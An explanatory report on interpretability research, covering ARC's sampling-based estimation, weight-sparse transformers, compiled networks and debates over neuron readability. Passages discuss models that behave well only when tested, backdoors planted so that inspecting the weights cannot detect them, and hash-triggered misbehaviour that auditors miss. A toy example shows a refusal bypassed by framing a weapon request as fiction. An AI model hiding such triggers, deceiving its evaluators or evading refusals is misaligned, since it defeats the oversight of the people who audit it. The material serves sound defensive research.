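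They looked for a general procedure that takes any set of such arguments and returns a best guess. They wanted it to satisfy six conditions, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but knew of no procedure that did. They also did not expect every valid new argument to improve an estimate.

Small errors with no known pattern are the main obstacle to shorter proofs about the largest-number network. Estimates are attractive for networks because they don't require a proof that these errors cancel. An estimator can presume that the errors' signs are independent until somebody finds a pattern.

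### The matching sampling principle

ARC now judges its estimates by comparing them with random sampling. Its central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, concerns a network that takes a context c and a random input x and outputs a number. An estimator G has to find the average output over x for a given c. It receives the network's weights, the context, a tolerance ε, and an explanation of the network's structure, called π. According to the conjecture, every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation, that together meet four conditions:

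- The length of π is at most proportional to the number of weights.
- The running time of G is at most proportional to that of 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Averaged over random contexts, the squared error of G is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output.
- G is mechanistic.

The limits on time and error are the same as for ordinary sampling. With ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs, and its expected squared error is one ten-thousandth of the variance.

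The context is there to stop G from copying the average out of π. Without it, there would be only one average, and π could contain it. With a 100-bit context there are about 10^30 averages, far too many to list in π.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but without the requirement that the estimator be mechanistic, the conjecture would be close to trivial, because sampling meets the other limits on average. Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from structure and does not assume that the inputs it has checked are typical. Suppose G runs a network on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time, while π suggests an average of zero and gives no reason why the outputs should be alike. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. ARC wants G to return 100/2^n, which is practically zero for large n. If the network does output 1 on every input, G will be badly wrong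 until somebody supplies an explanation that accounts for this.

A good explanation can also help G allocate its computation. ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits, only ten of which affect the output. A sampler needs about 10,000 runs to distinguish an average output of 0.49 from one of 0.5. If π identifies the ten bits, G can run all 1,024 combinations of their values and get the exact average.

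People do not have to be able to read π, because only an algorithm will use it. ARC expects it to be as large as the network and possibly as incomprehensible. The approach therefore drops two requirements for a formal account: a bound that holds for every input, and terms that people can compare with a specification. G also does not have to check that π is true. In the version meant for practical use, a second program builds π while the network trains, in about the same time as training. The accuracy guarantee would then hold on average over the randomness of training, so it could fail for a particular network.

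### Passing a distribution through the layers

ARC's main result so far concerns multi-layer perceptrons whose weights are random, as they are before training. These networks need no explanation π, because their weights have no structure. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents cumulant propagation, a method for estimating a network's average output without running it on any input. The method passes a summary of the input distribution through the network, one layer at a time.

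The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian, or bell curve, so they measure how far a distribution departs from one.

Here is a small example, which uses the network for the absolute value, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with one more unit after it:

h(x) = ReLU(f(x) − 1)

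Let x be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Each of the two units in f then has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341, so the mean of f is 0.798. If we assume the units are independent, the variance of f is the sum of their variances, 0.682. But one unit is always off when the other is on, so their covariance is −0.159. Adding this twice lowers the variance of f to 0.363.

The last step is to average a ReLU over a distribution that we know only through its cumulants. This average has an exact formula when the distribution is Gaussian, and the third-order cumulant adds a correction to it.

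| What we track | Estimated average of h |
|---|---|
| Averages and variances | 0.238 |
| Covariance as well | 0.153 |
| Third-order cumulant as well | 0.165 |
| True value | 0.167 |

The approximation gets better in wide random networks because each neuron adds up many weakly related inputs, so its total is close to Gaussian. Wu and colleagues found that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width of the network and K is the highest order tracked.

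Higher orders require a lot of computation, because 256 neurons have 256³, or about 16.8 million, third-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues reduce the computation by a factor of about n by storing the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form. They also separately handle cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. The covariance of two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, but the variance of a single neuron does not, so an approximation that works for covariances fails for variances. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped shrinking with width.

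### Faster than sampling

For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the network's width. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the speed-up is proportional to the width. The theorem holds only when the squared error is of order 1/n² or smaller. It also covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although the team believes the proof can be extended.

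The experiments did use ReLU. The team compared its estimates for networks of width 256 with averages over 17 billion samples. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm did about 1,000 times better than sampling at the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, they usually did 10 to 100 times better, and in some cases the algorithm needed less than a hundredth of the operations sampling did. Sampling with evenly spread inputs improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

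Rare events matter more for safety. To test how well their algorithm estimates the probabilities of such events, Wu and colleagues replaced the final ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. They gave the algorithm about as many operations as 5,695 sample runs. With that budget, sampling does worse than always guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30 percent for probabilities 100 times smaller than that, or about 1 in 570,000. It beat every alternative until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

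These are averages over random networks and do not limit the error for any one of them. The savings are in arithmetic operations, not in time. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that ARC's algorithms often take longer than sampling on real hardware, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise them.

Depth is a more basic problem. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm began to do worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. ARC later opened a contest to improve on its methods and allowed any approach, including sampling. The first prize round used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons, and the best entries tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers chose 16 layers of 1,024 neurons for the second round to give methods like cumulant propagation a better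 chance. A language model can have dozens of layers, so the theorem's advantage at fixed depth and growing width may not carry over to such a model, even before training.

### What training changes

Training gives the weights structure that may not show up in low-order cumulants. For example, let a and b be independent, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let c = a·b. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are zero. An estimator that stopped at covariances would estimate the average of a·b·c as zero, but the product is always 1. Third-order cumulants would reveal this, but a similar pattern among ten numbers would require tenth-order cumulants. Random weights rarely produce strong patterns of this kind, but training may produce them because they are useful. ARC therefore expects to need an explanation that specifies which high-order cumulants to track.

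It has tried to explain some very small trained networks. *AlgZoo* presents a collection of them, including recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. A recurrent network reads the sequence one number at a time and reuses the same weights at each step.

The smallest network has ten weights and takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, as input. Its output depends on whether a₀·x₀ is larger than a₁·x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in each of six wedges of the plane. In four wedges, the signs of the inputs and the relative size of a₀ and a₁ guarantee the right answer. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ differ by about one part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong only in two slivers beside the line x₀ = x₁, which make up about 1/(2π · 2,048) of the plane, or one part in 13,000. This estimate is very close to the measured error rate,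 and confirming it by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

A network with 32 weights took much more work, and the resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. The next network the researchers studied closely has 432 weights and is 95.3 percent accurate. They worked out what 5 of its 16 neurons compute, such as the largest number so far, but could not turn these findings into a competitive estimate of the network's accuracy. They wrote that doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

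Results on small language models are also mixed. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests on transformers with one to four layers and about a million weights. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular unlikely token first, when the true probability was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The best method that used the model's internals split each final activation vector into two parts and assumed that the parts were independent. It could then combine every first part with every second part, so 1,000 runs gave a million combinations. This method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for that bias.

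Since then, ARC does not appear to have published a method that matches sampling on trained networks of more than toy size. It successfully used its estimates instead of samples to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### Two bets

In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Paul Christiano, who had returned to lead ARC, described its plan as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. People have eventually explained essentially every regularity of this kind, such as simulated billiard balls gathering on one side of a table or a search algorithm succeeding far more often than expected. Christiano thinks this bet is very likely right, and he sees neural networks as more complex than other computations but not different in kind.

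The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and explained phenomena by hand. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, finds far more complex ones, and ARC hopes that gradient descent can find their explanations too. Christiano thinks this is less likely than not, and gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

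The history of mathematics supports the first bet better than the second. It shows that people can explain the regularities they notice, but these tend to be simple enough for people to think about. Comparing a network with 32 weights to one with 432 gives some evidence that explanations quickly become harder to find as networks grow, though researchers worked on both largely by hand, and ARC intends to automate the search.

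David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, doubts that the plan will work. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he points out that some of what a language model does has no explanation inside the model. For example, it continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training texts did. But if an explanation can include that as a brute fact, it might also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as one, and then it could not expose a model that behaves well only to pass tests.

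Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational setting, such as one chess program's win rate against another. It would accept brute facts only about data from outside that setting, and would prefer simple ones. That "Obama" follows "Barack" is a simple fact, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticised, but ARC has not tested it yet, and Christiano wants to solve the computational case first.

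### Structure that nobody can find

An explanation may exist even if we cannot find it. One of ARC's ideas is to describe a trained network's weights as a random draw from some structured distribution, which π would specify. ARC notes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, pose a problem for this idea. A network could apply such a function to its own weights and then act on the result. The weights might look random even though the result was highly structured, so π would have to describe the result instead.

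Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of network can insert a behaviour that nobody can feasibly detect by inspecting the weights. This does not refute ARC's conjecture, because Wu and colleagues assume that the estimator has access to the training history, or to whatever process selected the weights. A program that monitored that process could record the insertion in π. But an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights would not have that history.

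Even a correct estimate can miss a planted behaviour if it covers the wrong inputs. Suppose a network misbehaves only when a 256-bit hash of its input, a fingerprint computed from that input, equals a stored value. Christiano and colleagues show that, under the presumption of independence, each hash value has an estimated probability of 2^-256 on random inputs, which is negligible. But whoever planted the behaviour can trigger it at will by choosing an input first and storing its hash in the network. Hilton suggests that an estimator might be able to work with a distribution such as "all inputs with this hash", even if nobody can produce an example of such an input. However, the auditor would need to know that the network checks the hash before choosing that distribution.

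## Networks whose own parts can be read

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they had concluded that ordinary neurons were unreadable, but every such replacement differs from the original network. If people could read the network's own neurons and weights, there would be no difference to bound. Some researchers have trained networks to be readable in this way, and in late 2026 others argued that ordinary networks are already mostly readable.

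### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, every MLP neuron is connected to every entry of the residual stream, so its input is a sum of hundreds or thousands of terms. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers whose weights are almost all zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

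Training starts with an ordinary network. After each step, the program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer as training continues. A zeroed weight can return if its next update makes it larger than one of the kept weights. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

The models learned from Python code, and the team tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. To find the circuit for a task, the team gave every node an on/off switch and froze switched-off nodes at their average activation over the training data. A second round of training set the switches to keep both the task error and the number of remaining nodes low. Nodes are much smaller than attention heads. Each is a single neuron, a single channel inside a head, or a point where a component reads or writes one entry of the residual stream.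 An edge is one nonzero weight.

The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits found in the same way in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

### A circuit with nine edges

In one task, the model has to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges:

- Four edges lead from two entries of the opening token's vector to two neurons in the first MLP.
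- Two edges lead from these neurons to two other entries of the residual stream. One is a "quote detector", which is positive for both kinds of opening quote. The other is a "quote type classifier", which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
- Two edges lead into an attention head ten layers later. The detector determines how much attention the opening token receives, and the classifier supplies the content that the head moves.
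- The last edge writes that content into the residual stream at the final token, where its sign determines which quote the model predicts.

If the opening quote has an attention score of 6 and nine other tokens have scores of 0, the quote gets e^6/(e^6 + 9), or 98 percent, of the attention. If the classifier is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the final token receives about 0.98 or −0.98.

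The drawing also suggests that the unfinished line `f("a") + g('b` could cause trouble. Both opening quotes activate the detector, so they would get equal attention and their classifier values would cancel. Something outside the nine edges would then have to determine the answer. Gao and colleagues say they are confident in the mechanism only for prompts like those in the task.

### Ablations and a predicted failure

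The evidence for these circuits comes from ablations on samples, not from proofs. Freezing every node outside a circuit at its average value preserved performance on the task, while removing the circuit's few nodes from the intact model severely reduced it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

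Another weakness is that the search rewards circuits for doing the task well, not for matching the full model, so it could select a circuit that the full model hardly uses. A 2026 critique is titled "Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful". *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) cites this critique but is more optimistic, and extends the claim of readability to single weights.

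The strongest evidence that the circuits are real is that the team used one to predict a failure. In this task, the model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. But an average cannot distinguish two open brackets among 20 tokens from one among ten. The team therefore expected the model to close long nested lists with only one bracket, and it did, even without pruning. Adding an open bracket in a comment before a flat list made the model close the list with two.

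The explanation of a circuit leaves out most of the edges around it. The two neurons and two attention channels in the quote circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The bracket circuit's components have about 1,500 edges in total, and the simplified drawing shows four. The unused edges may matter on other inputs. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, which it chose because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

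In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares these circuits with the GPT-2 circuit for names, whose heads have 64 channels each. He writes that his team can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The difference is impressive, but his team's model was trained to be easy to explain, unlike GPT-2.

### The cost of sparsity

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. With a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. So far this has worked only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues described going further as a challenge in November 2026. Gao and colleagues do not expect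 anyone to train a leading commercial model this way.

They also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model and connected the two at every layer with "bridges", which translate each model's activations into the other's. In part of the training, they ran some layers in one model and the rest in the other, and penalised any change in the predictions.

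The team then gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote, changed the quote type in the sparse model, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar edit, which should have made the model treat "return True" as "while True" and add a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information. But a bridged sparse model is again a replacement network, so its explanations need a bound on the gap between it and the dense model.

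### Compiling programs and extracting them

A more direct way to get a readable network is to start with the explanation. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues published in 2023, turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what transformers do. Attention heads select positions and combine values from them, MLPs apply functions at each position, and every variable gets its own entries in the residual stream.

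Miller and colleagues compared patching methods using a compiled program that computes the share of "x" characters so far. An MLP marks each "x" with 1 and every other character with 0, and an attention head averages the marks. For "xaxb" the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. We know what every part is for because the compiler put it there. The compiled network can still introduce small numerical errors. For example, attention never gives an unwanted token a weight of exactly zero, though a difference of 100 in the scores brings it below 10^-43.

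Compiled networks are useful for testing interpretability methods because researchers know the program each network implements. They do not solve the original problem, since people use training for tasks they cannot write programs for.

In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues extracted Python programs from trained recurrent networks. Their method tries to rewrite a network's internal state as a few whole numbers or bits. It then lists the next state for each state and input, and searches for a short formula that reproduces the list. The method produced a correct program for 32 of 62 simple tasks. GPT-4, writing programs itself, solved 30 of the 62 but failed on 13 of the 32 that the method solved.

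Extracted programs could make proofs very short. To add two binary numbers digit by digit, a network only has to remember whether it is carrying a one. If it had exactly two internal states, there would be eight cases to check (two states times four pairs of digits). Checking them would prove that the network and the program agree on numbers of any length, because every step starts from a state that has already been checked. The states of a trained network usually only cluster around such values, so a proof would also have to show that no step can move a state out of its cluster.

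### The case that ordinary neurons are readable

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had been wrong to give up on ordinary neurons. Cammarata had helped find the example that introduced superposition. In that example, from the image classifier InceptionV1, a feature for cars seemed to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs, as if the network were storing it there. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination back out, so nothing was being stored.

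He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements from later networks, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the improved version. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, whereas the theory of superposition predicts that they would mix unrelated concepts. This is good evidence that InceptionV1's design caused much of the difficulty in interpreting its neurons, though the interpretable network is a modified version.

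For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started had rated only about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. He thinks many neurons appear mixed because they grew gradually during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on which activations one ignores as too weak and on what counts as one job.

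Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested another Qwen model more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, or experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. AI agents wrote descriptions of individual neurons, and a second model used them to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text.

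That accuracy would be much less useful for monitoring rare events. Suppose a neuron is active in one of every 1,000 passages, and the predictions are wrong for 5 percent of the passages where it is active and 5 percent of those where it is inactive. Out of 100,000 passages, they would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the research lab Transluce, similarly reports that a model's activity can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. The paper also identifies small groups of neurons for the steps from a city to its state and from the state to its capital. Such circuits need no error nodes, because the neurons are part of the model itself.

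*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks mixed if one considers only its inputs, but it has the same effect in both cases. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

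### Many readable neurons

The main objection is that being able to read individual neurons does not explain complex behaviour. The examples so far are mostly small, such as verb endings, capitals and quotation marks. When Gao announced the sparse models on the Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues also think capable models might do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

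Reactions to Cammarata's essay were divided. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but not a significant update. ARC's Jacob Hilton estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. This is compatible with Cammarata's 90 percent, because researchers could know what most of a model's individual parts mean without understanding what those parts compute together.

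The number of neurons involved is also large. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep for each token if their loss may rise by at most 2.9 percent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion weights | 14,000 and 286,000 |
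| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Each neuron may be readable, but an account of a single token in the largest Gemma model would have to combine the effects of about 286,000 neurons and would still leave out part of the computation.

### Proving how the parts combine

Even perfect descriptions of what each neuron detects would not determine what a network does. Suppose a model refuses a request when the sum of three neurons' contributions exceeds 5. One neuron detects weapons and adds 3, another detects requests for instructions and adds 3, and a third detects fiction and subtracts 2. The model refuses to give instructions for a weapon (3 + 3 = 6) but complies if the request is part of a story (6 − 2 = 4). If the third neuron subtracted 0.5 instead, all three descriptions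 would stay the same, but the model would refuse both requests (6 − 0.5 = 5.5 for the story).

A proof also has to cover the neurons left out of the explanation. If 10,000 weakly active neurons can each change the total by 0.001, together they can change it by 10. On ordinary text, their effects may almost always cancel, which would explain why removing weak activations does little damage on average.

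Sparse weights should make such effects easier to bound. Worst-case assumptions can overestimate an error by a factor of about 10^18 over ten rounds of sums of 4,096 terms each. With four terms in each sum, the factor falls to about 1,000.

The quote circuit would be a natural first target for a proof. The proof would have to specify a set of Python contexts, such as all those up to a certain length with a single opening quote, and show that nothing outside the nine edges can reverse the sign at the final token. Gao and colleagues did not attempt such a proof. Their sparse models have between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights, whereas the vision transformers in the 2025 verification competition had at most 76,000 weights in total.
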